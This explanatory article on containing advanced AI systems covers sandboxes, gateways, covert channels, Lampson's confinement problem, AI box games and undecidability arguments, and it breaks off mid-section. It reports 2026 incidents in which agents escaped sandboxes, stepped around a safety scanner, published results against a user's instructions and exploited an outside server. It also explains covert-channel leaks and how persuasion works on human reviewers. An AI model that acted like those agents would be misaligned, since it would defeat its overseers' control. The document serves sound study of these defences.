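# Containment of advanced AI systems: isolation, communication channels, and when to suspend and reopen them

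## What containment is and where the idea came from

Containment of an AI system means limiting what the system can reach and affect by means that do not depend on its cooperation, as a locked door keeps someone in a room whether or not they agree to stay. It is also called AI boxing or AI confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three names as equivalent. The subject belongs partly to computer security, where engineers have run untrusted programs for half a century, and partly to AI safety research, where people first discussed it for machines more intelligent than their makers.

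### A coding agent and its boundary

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them, reads the results and tries again until it finishes a task. An operator might ask it to repair a faulty program. To do this, the agent must download software packages, the ready-made components on which most programs depend, from an outside registry. It also needs somewhere outside to report its results, such as a repository where a human reviewer will read the proposed repair.

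The **boundary** separates the resources the operator has authorised the agent to use from everything else. The files of the faulty program are inside it, while the company's payroll database and most of the internet are outside. The boundary defines only what the agent is permitted to use. Part of it is enforced by a **sandbox**, an isolated computing environment in which the agent's code and actions run, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). A sandbox can still allow access that the operator hasn't authorised. For example, if someone leaves the payroll password in a file inside the sandbox and the network allows the connection, the agent can reach the payroll database without breaking any of the sandbox's protections.

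A **channel** is any path by which information or effects cross the boundary. Channels here include the package download, the results repository and, easily forgotten, the reviewer who reads the report and acts on it. Downloading a package also produces **egress**, which is traffic leaving the sandbox, because the agent has to send a request to get it. The operator can restrict egress with an **allowlist**, a list of the only destinations the agent may contact. Here the list would have two entries, the package server and the results repository.

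If the software that applies that list runs inside the sandbox, an agent that gains control of the sandbox also gains control of the list. Designers therefore put the check in a **gateway**, a service outside the agent's control that all permitted traffic must pass through. A gateway can also check more than the address, for instance by allowing downloads from the registry but refusing uploads to it.

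An **air gap** means that the system has no network connection to the outside. The operator of an air-gapped coding agent copies the packages in beforehand and carries the results out by hand. Those results are still a communication channel. There may also be **covert channels**, which carry information although nobody built them for communication. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

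### Alignment, monitoring and shutdown

People often confuse containment with other safeguards. Alignment concerns what the system tries to do, monitoring means seeing what it does, and shutdown means stopping it. The easiest way to tell them apart is to consider what happens when each one fails.

Suppose alignment fails in an agent assigned to repair a program. The agent finds the repair too hard and tries to download a finished answer from a stranger's server. The gateway blocks the connection because the server is not on the allowlist, regardless of the agent's reasons. But containment only restricts what crosses the boundary, so it would not stop the agent from staying inside and falsely reporting that the program now works. A reviewer would have to run the program to find out.

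Or suppose containment fails because the operator added a third destination to the allowlist for an earlier job and forgot to remove it. A well-aligned agent won't use it. If a badly aligned agent does, the operator can find out through monitoring, provided the log covers permitted as well as refused traffic. Shutdown then ends the run, but it can't bring back data that has already left or stop a program that the agent has started on someone else's machine.

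If monitoring fails, shutdown usually fails too, because nobody knows there is a reason to stop the agent, but the agent is still contained. If it misbehaves on Friday evening and nobody reads the log until Monday, it remains behind the gateway all weekend. Containment also still applies when shutdown is late or incomplete, as when the operator stops the agent but a process it started keeps running inside the sandbox.

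Monitoring and shutdown also depend on containment. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, suggested tripwires, which watch a running system and shut it down when it appears to behave dangerously. Babcock and colleagues point out that a system with full control of its hardware might remove or bypass them. Security boundaries within the container can prevent the system from reaching the tripwires or learning what they are. For the coding agent, this means that, at a minimum, the log must be stored outside the sandbox.

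Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, build the same separation into a formal model. They use "sandbox" more broadly, for the whole controlled experiment around a system, and write it as

$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$$

with $B$ for the boundary, $M$ for the monitoring and $I$ for the means of intervention. The other letters stand for the system that the experimenter is testing ($U$), its surroundings ($E$), the inputs the experimenter can vary ($C$), the preserved evidence ($A$) and the risk that remains ($R$). In their example of a warehouse robot, network segmentation and a guarded work area make up $B$, records of force and timing make up $M$, and a relay that cuts in when contact exceeds the permitted limit is $I$. A designer can get any one of these right and the others wrong.

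### Lampson's confinement problem

The technical problem dates from the era of shared mainframes. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. Security engineers already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not granted it, but not how to stop it from passing on the data it needed for its work. Lampson called this the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would prevent leaks from any program, even if the program might no longer work under confinement. He regarded leaks as worse than bad work in one respect, because bad work leaves wrong outputs as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

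Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as the service writing the data into a file in its owner's directory, but others are subtler. The service's owner must get a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in the amount. Restricting the bill's format limits this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. On a system that forbids reading and writing the same file at once, a file can act as a shared switch, which one program sets by holding the file open and another reads by trying to open it. Three such files, one for the data and two to keep the programs in step, can carry a stream of bits. A service can also vary its load on the machine so that another program can observe the slowdown. That channel is noisy, but encodings from information theory can get data through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

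Lampson sorted these paths into storage (the files), legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels (the load on the machine). Security researchers later widened "covert channel" to include misused storage, such as the file locks, and that broader meaning is now the usual one.

He then looked for rules that would block every path. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If it meets that condition, total isolation, under which it calls no other program, is enough to confine it. Lampson dismissed total isolation as impractical, since even a request to the operating system counts as a call. His workable replacement, transitivity, lets the program call others that are either trusted or also confined. The customer has to trust the operating system's supervisor, which must block leaks through storage and guard the remaining channels. For those he proposed masking,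 in which the customer determines what the program puts into them, and enforcement, in which the supervisor makes the program's behaviour match, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk activity. Masking lets customers determine their own bill, which Lampson conceded sounds absurd, but purchase orders work the same way, in that the vendor publishes the terms, the customer computes the sum and the vendor may refuse the job. Where enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information a covert channel can carry.

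The same rules apply to the coding agent with little change. Total isolation would leave it unable to get packages or report back. Transitivity requires that any tool or second AI system it calls either run under the same restrictions or be trusted by the operator. Masking requires the operator to fix the list of packages before the run. Without a fixed list, the agent's choice of package can leak information, just as the amount on the bill can. If the registry offers 1,024 packages and an outsider can read its download log, each request can convey ten bits ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$), even though every request goes to a destination on the allowlist.

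The weak point is that a designer has to list every channel before blocking it, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this for a system of even moderate complexity. He acknowledged that his argument that confinement is possible rests on the examples he could think of. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. One remedy would be to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but users can also sense time without the computer.

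Writers on AI have borrowed Lampson's rules freely and sometimes carelessly. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists all four as minimum requirements for effective confinement. The four make little sense together, because a totally isolated program makes no calls, so the transitivity rule would never apply. Lampson offered transitivity because total isolation was unusable.

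The differences between Lampson's program and an AI agent are more serious. Lampson's service leaks data to an owner who is ready to receive it. An agent can do harm without a recipient, may do so as easily by deleting something as by disclosing it, and can look for a channel while it runs. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), from the University of Oxford, extends Lampson's setting from specified programs to learned strategic agents.

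### Oracles and leakproofing

Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, were interested in confinement for a different reason: to protect the outside world from the program. In 1986 Eric Drexler suggested confining such machines so that people could study and use their outputs safely. A later version of the idea is the oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An oracle version of the coding agent would only tell the reviewer what to change, without running code or downloading packages.

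That design closes most of the channels in the example, but the reviewer is still one. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable challenges even in a design this narrow. An answer can contain an argument, an offer or a threat. The 2024 survey gives the example of an AI that offers to cure a guard's sick relative in exchange for its freedom. Lampson did not need to consider persuasion, because nothing in his note depends on anyone being persuaded by a bill.

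In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "leakproof" singularity, in which AI systems are confined to simulated worlds, but he also saw a problem with it. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) relates his point, completely confining a machine to a virtual world makes all information about the real world classified, so the machine cannot help with any real problem. The paper also formally defines containment, using two conditions. The machine must not leak classified information while computing, and none of its outputs may leak any, whatever the input. A leak through the cooling fan would violate the first condition, and a manipulative answer would violate the second.

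In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011, though later authors date it to 2012), Yampolskiy took up Chalmers's proposal and defined the "AI confinement problem" in Lampson's terms. He contributed a communication protocol meant to exclude hidden messages, a scale that ranks levels of communication by how much information they share, and the idea of safe questions to ask such a machine. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the system. In his later essay, he thought long-term secure confinement was unlikely and hoped to gain researchers a little time. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle.

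### Containers for testing

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy turned containment into a laboratory engineering problem. In their first paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they expect prudent teams to test an AGI (artificial general intelligence, comparable to a person at most cognitive tasks) before using it. The container must keep those tests from doing harm and allow researchers to trust the results.

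The 2017 guidelines spell out what the barriers have to stop. Babcock and colleagues assume that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to seek self-preservation and resources, and they note that if this is false it still gives a useful upper bound on the difficulty. Such a system might falsify tests, manipulate the people who run them, gather resources, attack other computers or hide copies of itself in firmware, the software built into hardware devices. They do not sort these dangers by purpose. Applied to the coding agent, the division looks like this:

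| What the container must prevent | In the example | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on outside computers | The agent breaks into the registry | Safety |
| Acquiring extra resources | It runs work on machines nobody assigned to it | Safety, and also results, since the extra computing power inflates its score |
| Lasting changes to hardware | Something from one run survives the reset and affects the next | Both |
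| Tampering with tests | It alters the tests that judge its repair | Trustworthy results |
| Tampering with monitoring | It edits the log | Both, since operators rely on the log to judge the run and to stop it |
| Manipulating staff | Its report talks the reviewer into granting access, or into passing a bad repair | Safety in the first case, results in the second |

Babcock and colleagues rejected the air gap as a complete answer because disconnection deals with only the first row of the table and part of the second. It does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. A team that checks only whether the system can get out may end up with an isolated machine and a worthless safety evaluation, and might then rely on that evaluation to release the system. Singh and colleagues propose the rule that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of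 evidence it needs, and containment is only one of the assumptions behind such a claim.

The guidelines also grade containment by how much it burdens the researchers. Heavy containment should withstand a superintelligence, for example by limiting output to a few yes-or-no answers. Medium containment adds burdens that a responsible team could bear in a competitive field, such as independent supervision in real time. Light containment uses convenient tools like virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, so the coding agent's virtual machine and gateway count as light. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were unlikely to hold a superintelligence. They also had evidence that these measures could fail against something much less capable, since every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years.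 They concluded that a container should combine several dissimilar mechanisms with intrusion detection, so that a single flaw does not compromise the whole container.

Containment was meant to be temporary. Babcock and colleagues describe it as a tool for developing AI with more robust properties, such as value learning (the system learns what people value and furthers it) and corrigibility (it helps its makers correct it, or at least does not resist). A system with both would need no container, but they thought developers were very unlikely to get it right on the first try. Containment also conflicts with value learning, because a container works better if the system knows little about people, while value learning requires it to know a good deal.

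The guidelines are written mainly for a laboratory that can unplug its machines from the internet and has a small, carefully screened staff. Neither assumption holds for a coding agent that downloads packages during ordinary work, and by 2026 developers were training and testing highly capable agents with routes to live networks. From July of that year, several developers disclosed containment failures, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two developers cut live internet access until their safeguards improved.

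## The case for containment and its limits

The argument for containing an AI system does not assume that the system is dangerous. It has four premises:

1. The operator does not fully know how the system is disposed to act.
2. The system can cause harm outside its boundary.
3. Nobody can undo some of that harm.
4. Limiting what the system can reach lowers the harm it causes, whatever its dispositions.

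Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to limit the system's reach before learning about its dispositions. How strict the limits should be also depends on their drawbacks.

### Whether the premises hold

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is evidence that testing models before use doesn't tell developers enough about the models' dispositions. During limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a developer who correctly predicts a model's behaviour over an hour could still be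 wrong about its behaviour over a day.

More testing would help, but containment has to come first. *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a stronger claim. He told the New York City Council in October 2026 that developers don't know how to prevent models from developing goals of their own, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). This is one former employee's judgement, and the case for containment does not depend on it, because someone who thinks Coxon is wrong can still accept that the operator doesn't know whether a model has developed such goals.

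Whether a system can cause harm outside its containment depends on its abilities and on what it is connected to. There is little doubt that recent agents can. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks of one another that their systems had reached outside infrastructure during tests. All three companies described these tests as controlled evaluations, so keeping a model unreleased does not guarantee that outsiders are safe from it.

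An engineer can restore a deleted file or take down a web page, but information that others have already seen is harder to take back. OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, when it uploaded its result to GitHub, the public site where contestants share code. It had been instructed to post the result only on an internal messaging service. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several contestants had already seen the method, and six later records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One of those records came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the upload and built on it when the firm Prime Intellect tried it on the contest. Nobody was hurt, because the upload contained a useful idea about training, but closing the submission would have been just as late if it had contained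 a customer database.

Quick monitoring and rollback would be enough if operators could reverse every harm. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI developer from public documents. One weakness they flagged was a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which is long given how fast agents act.

The last premise, that limiting reach lowers harm whatever the dispositions, is true in one sense and doubtful in another. Let $A$ be the set of actions the system can take on the outside world, $A'$ the smaller set that remains after a restriction, and $H(a)$ the harm from action $a$. Then

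$$A' \subseteq A \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{a \in A'} H(a) \le \max_{a \in A} H(a).$$

Giving a system fewer options never makes the worst it can do any worse, whatever its dispositions, because the formula doesn't include them. But it can make the system's actual behaviour worse, as it did in the NanoGPT case. If the route to GitHub had been open, the model would have made an ordinary upload. Because the route was closed, the model looked for a weakness in the sandbox and found one after about an hour. The restriction also failed to shrink $A$, because the upload was still possible. A designer can rely on the inequality only for actions that the system really can't take.

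Two more qualifications apply. Containment also keeps a system from preventing harm outside, for instance by warning strangers about a flaw it has discovered, so the premise covers only harm the system itself causes. And operators may respond to a container by putting something more dangerous in it. Carlucci and colleagues list among their hazards a state in which the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Containment that was adequate for one model must be reassessed for the next.

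### Three threats

A system can get outside its boundary because the operator made a mistake, because the system continued its task past a restriction, or because someone hijacked it or it was working against its operator. These causes need different defences.

Containment can fail through operator error, without any unusual behaviour from the system. In the Anthropic incident, an outside evaluation partner had exposed live infrastructure by mistake. Meta also blamed a misconfigured test. Better sandbox software would not necessarily have helped, because it can still let the system out if its settings are wrong. Carlucci and colleagues looked for the organisational roots of such errors. In the public record they found access controls, command allowlists, automated tests and sandboxes, but no named party responsible for writing the policy that each of these enforces. They also found that someone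 had authority to expand a model's deployment, but found nobody with authority to reduce it. They note that companies may have such people without naming them in public documents. Still, the finding suggests that a forgotten allowlist entry can survive because nobody is responsible for removing it.

OpenAI observed persistence in two cases. In the NanoGPT case, the model had conflicting instructions. Its user wanted the results posted internally, but the contest rules required entrants to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest rules and treated the sandbox as an obstacle. In the other case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When an automated scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner in steps that could each look acceptable alone. It also told the user in its comments that it was circumventing the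 check. This suggests persistence rather than deception, because a system trying to deceive its operator would have kept quiet.

*The AGI Containment Problem* described this kind of failure ten years earlier, using the example of an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest score. The AI treats bugs as part of the game, just like jumps, so it exploits them. If a flaw gives it access to the underlying computer and a still higher score, it exploits that too, without malice. The defence is to put the enforcement where the system can't alter it and to judge whole runs as well as single actions. OpenAI paused access, then added evaluations based on the incidents, training to keep the model aligned over long runs, a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and more visibility and control for users. These changes address the model's behaviour or people's ability to see and stop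 it, but none strengthens the boundary, even though a boundary was among the things that had failed.

An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, such as a software package's documentation. A system might also oppose its operator because of goals it acquired in training. In both cases the designer faces an adversary that may hide what it is doing. *The AGI Containment Problem* argues that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even when it lacks the property being tested, so good test results count for less. The 2026 disclosures are weak evidence for this threat. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to the models' search for information that would improve their test performance, which is another example of persistence. But a system that concealed its purpose would also leave less evidence of it, so a designer can't rule out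 opposition based on these cases.

The table shows why a single strong defence is a poor plan.

| Defence | Against operator error | Against persistence | Against hijacking or opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person checks the settings | Strong | Weak, since the settings may be correct | Weak |
| Clear instructions about what is off limits | Useful if the system reports unexpected access | Useful while the system remembers them | None |
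| Enforcement outside the system's control | None if the settings are wrong | Strong | Necessary, but needs support |
| A monitor that reads the whole run | Useful | Strong | Useful until the system learns to look innocent |
| Several dissimilar barriers | Useful if one has the right settings | Strong | Strong |

### The undecidability result

Some critics think containment can't work even in principle. The best-known argument, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, first circulated in 2016 and published in 2021), rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can solve it for every program and input.

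Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world, $D$, as input and acts on the world. They call it containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always finishes and correctly determines whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm anyone.

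They assume that $R$ can simulate any other program, that $D$ can include any input to such a program, and that the language of $R$ contains an operation, $\text{HarmHumans}()$, which harms people in a finite time. They also suppose, generously, that somebody has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language.

The proof takes an arbitrary program $T$ with input $I$ and builds a new program, $\text{HaltHarm}$, which does two things in order. It runs $T$ on $I$, which affects nobody because $T$ only computes. Then it runs $\text{HarmHumans}()$. It gets to the harmful step only if $T$ stops, so

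$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{TRUE} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

A correct $\text{Harm}$ procedure would therefore solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, no such procedure exists.

The same result holds for properties other than harm. Rice's theorem (1953) covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which uses the same construction, a program that first runs another program that may never stop and then does whatever is in question. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

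It follows that no procedure can judge every program correctly, but people may still be able to judge a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the busy beaver, the very simple program that writes the most symbols among all those of its size that eventually stop. In 2016 the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and people believed that about 40 others would never stop but could not prove it. Identifying busy beavers is undecidable in general, but an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024.

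Engineers also verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling. Melo and colleagues want to build AI this way, from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, with a constraint that forces the system to stop after finitely many steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected such restrictions, arguing that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change must take in the state of the world and run in a fully general programming language. This disagreement is about future designs. Operators can't apply Melo and colleagues' method to present-day language models, which weren't built from proven operations.

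### Refusing traffic without judging the program

An operator can stop a program's traffic without deciding whether the program is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues define "containable" to mean that harmful actions are blocked and all others are allowed, and the difficulty comes from requiring both. A gateway that refuses every request blocks harmful network traffic from any program without analysing it, but it also blocks every harmless request. A slightly less restrictive gateway uses an allowlist. It compares each request's destination with a finite list, and that comparison always finishes. The halting problem doesn't arise because the gateway checks each request when it arrives and doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

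Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. A monitor that can only halt the program can enforce only rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens", as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) summarise the result. According to Basin et al. (2012), the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether the program has complied, and a run that complies must contain no violation at any earlier point. A rule against traffic to unlisted destinations meets both conditions, but a rule against harm to people does not, because the harm may occur weeks after the request that caused it, in a place the gateway can't observe.

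A monitor can't enforce a rule against leaking secrets, because whether a request leaks a secret depends on what the agent would have requested if the secret had been different, and the monitor records only the run that took place. An allowlist therefore can't stop the coding agent from leaking a secret through its choice of packages.

Refusal has other limits. It covers only paths that go through the gateway, so it doesn't stop covert channels that bypass it. The gateway is a program and may have flaws, although engineers can keep it small enough to examine closely. And a system that can send nothing out is useless to its operator.

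Once the operator opens a channel for results, the reviewer again has to decide whether a program is harmful each time the coding agent proposes a repair, and no general procedure can do that. The reviewer can, however, follow the gateway's policy and reject any repair that is too long or too obscure to check. This policy rejects some good repairs, and it relies on the reviewer to follow it even when the agent's report gives excellent reasons for an exception.

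### People as a channel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that no box would hold a smarter-than-human AI as long as it could talk to someone, because "humans are not secure". People told him that they could just keep saying no, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI in a text chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, would receive a small sum for not letting him out. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. Later, after people offered much higher stakes, he played three more games, won one, lost two and stopped.

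Yudkowsky's three wins in five games can't be used to estimate how often gatekeepers would give in, because he chose opponents who said they could not imagine being persuaded. The rules also keep everything except the outcome secret, so nobody else can check how he won. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game and has the same strengths and weaknesses as evidence. The gatekeeper had been certain of winning but gave in after about four hours. The AI player was a housemate, and no money was at stake. Readers objected that the gatekeeper knew there was no dangerous AI on the other side, and that people who hold out easily may never write about it. At least two commenters had won as gatekeeper, one of them "with ease".

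Taken at face value, the games show that a person who has firmly resolved to refuse can still give in, but they don't measure how often gatekeepers fail. The rules are more informative, because they ban most of the precautions that a laboratory would take. Under Yudkowsky's protocol, one gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI, may not consult friends and may not stop talking before time is up. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players skip ahead a week and carry on. A laboratory can require two people to approve any new access, let either of them end the conversation and impose a real delay. The rules also protect the gatekeeper in one respect, because the AI wins only if it is released voluntarily. Handing over a blueprint that would free it doesn't count, whereas a real coding agent may need only an approved repair to escape.

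Better evidence on persuasion now exists, though it addresses a different question. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and were paid for time to prepare. Coaching the debaters to compete against the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

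The AI also increased charitable donations more than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

The most useful result for containment is that the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human message length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were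 inaccurate.

This suggests limiting how much an agent can write to the person who approves its requests, and having someone else check its claims. Neither measure makes the channel safe. The slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and a reviewer who gets shorter reports also learns less about the work. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. That would help against a slow campaign to change someone's mind, but the person approving requests can grant access before the effect fades.

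The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy or charity. They were not guarding anything and had no instruction to refuse. A trained reviewer with a written rule might resist persuasion much better, or might resist less after months of working with a helpful agent. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test existing relationships, and they note that messages within such relationships can be unusually effective. The experiments therefore strengthen the case for treating the reviewer as a channel, but they do not measure how much influence an AI system could exert through one.

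### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the incidents of 2026 show nothing more alarming than bad engineering. He called them "totally preventable" in an interview published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He believes the agents did what people had asked them to do, and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

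He has a good case about the sandboxes. The Anthropic and Meta incidents began with configuration errors, and OpenAI's agents got out through a vulnerability that better engineering might have removed. His claim about the agents is only partly right. They were pursuing assigned tasks, but in the NanoGPT case the model published its results even though the user had told it to post them internally.

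Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with LeCun, draws the opposite lesson from the same incidents. He told a conference in August that people won't be able to keep control of AI systems simply by outthinking them, and he attributes the escapes to the systems getting smarter. OpenAI's account supports both men. The sandbox had a flaw, as LeCun would expect, but earlier models had met the same kind of restriction, failed to find a way past it and given up on the upload. This suggests that a sandbox that contains one model can fail to contain its successor, even if nobody has changed it.

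LeCun's diagnosis is therefore an argument for containment, even though he dismisses fears of extinction. If leaky sandboxes caused the incidents, operators should build better ones, and they can't excuse a failure by saying that the AI went rogue. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who does fear extinction, asks for much the same thing. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that he wants the industry to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power. On 13 October, about 400 scientists, including Hinton but not LeCun, called for common containment standards, with advanced models isolated from outside networks at first.

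It is still disputed whether good engineering will keep pace with more capable systems. An operator who adopts LeCun's position has to show that it has kept pace for the particular model in the sandbox, and show it again when the model changes.

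## Choosing how much to isolate

An operator who decides to contain a system still has to decide what to leave within its reach. Four levels cover most of the choices. The strictest is an air gap, followed by an **offline replica**, which is a stored copy of outside resources, such as web pages, that the system uses in place of the live ones. A gateway with an allowlist is looser, and live access lets the system contact anything on the internet. This is how they compare for the coding agent, with each level keeping the threats from the rows above it:

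| Level | What the agent can do | What it costs to run | Which threats it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Repair and test the program, using packages that staff copied in beforehand | Staff carry material in and results out, and one missing package holds up the work | Tampering with the tests, misleading the reviewer, hiding something harmful in the repair |
| Offline replica | Also search documentation and forum answers as they stood on the day of copying | Somebody has to collect, store, index and refresh the copies | Instructions that an outsider planted in a page before the copying |
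| Gateway | Also download the newest packages and submit the repair directly | Somebody has to maintain the allowlist, approve additions and read the log | Leaks to permitted destinations, misuse of a permitted service |
| Live access | Also anything else a person can do online, such as opening an account or asking a stranger for help | Little to set up, but a great deal to watch | Attacks on any computer connected to the internet |

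The levels describe what the system can reach, but the machines it runs on may be connected to much more. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* reports that OpenAI's agents now train on an offline replica, but that the infrastructure around them is still online because running and supervising the experiments requires outside connections. The company's engineers have to keep the agents from using those connections. A replica on air-gapped machines would be safer, because an agent that got out of the replica would still have no network to reach.

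An operator can also combine levels. The coding agent could read documentation in a replica and get its packages through a gateway, so it sends nothing outside except the finished repair and requests for packages.

The main drawback of a gateway is that it takes up people's attention. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers, recommends an allowlist, so somebody has to work out what each job needs before it starts. An allowlist of destinations also doesn't limit what the agent does once it reaches them. In guidance for businesses, OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. A gateway would pass the payment if the vendor and amount were both permitted, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody had told the agent to sign. Data can also leak without an attacker. OpenAI's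 *Safety in building agents* warns that a model may send a connected service more private data than the user intended.

Human approval would catch some of this, but it would make agents less autonomous. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft faced this tradeoff with an agent that helps keep cloud services running. Human review made the agent safer, while permanent credentials let it work alone at greater risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control out of the model and into the software that runs it.

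OpenAI accepts that live access helps to teach models browsing and other web skills, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, but says it also gives a capable, misaligned agent a chance to affect systems that the company doesn't control. In one of Anthropic's cases, reported by ynet, the task was an ordinary one. Claude was supposed to carry out a scientific analysis with a tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, Claude exploited a weakness in the site to run the calculation on the university's server anyway. A gateway that checked only destinations would not have prevented this, because the university would have been on the allowlist.

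### The offline replica

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its most capable ("frontier") models without internet access. The models will instead use what the company calls an "offline world". Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* lists an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board among its parts. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep the browsers, computer-use tools and code environments their tasks require, and that only authorised agents may communicate. The change affects training, so OpenAI's products can still browse the live web for customers.

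Building such a replica starts with a crawler, an ordinary program that visits web pages and saves them. A second program then indexes their contents. During training, the agent types a query, the index returns a list of stored pages, and the agent opens one and follows its links to others. These requests never have to leave the operator's machines. If the agent requests a page the crawler didn't save, it gets an error.

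An agent can learn most research skills this way. It can practise wording queries, choosing between sources, noticing contradictions between pages and abandoning unproductive searches. The coding agent could learn to find the right page of a manual and, if the replica includes the package registry, to choose and install packages.

What a replica leaves out is easier to see with some notation. The content of a stored page depends only on its address, $a$, so we can write it as $r(a)$. What a live site returns can be written as

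$$f(a, q, h, t)$$

where $q$ is whatever the visitor sends, $h$ is what this visitor and everyone else did there before, and $t$ is the time. Copying fixes $t$ at one date. It also fixes $q$ and $h$ at whatever they were when the crawler called, which usually means an anonymous visitor who typed nothing.

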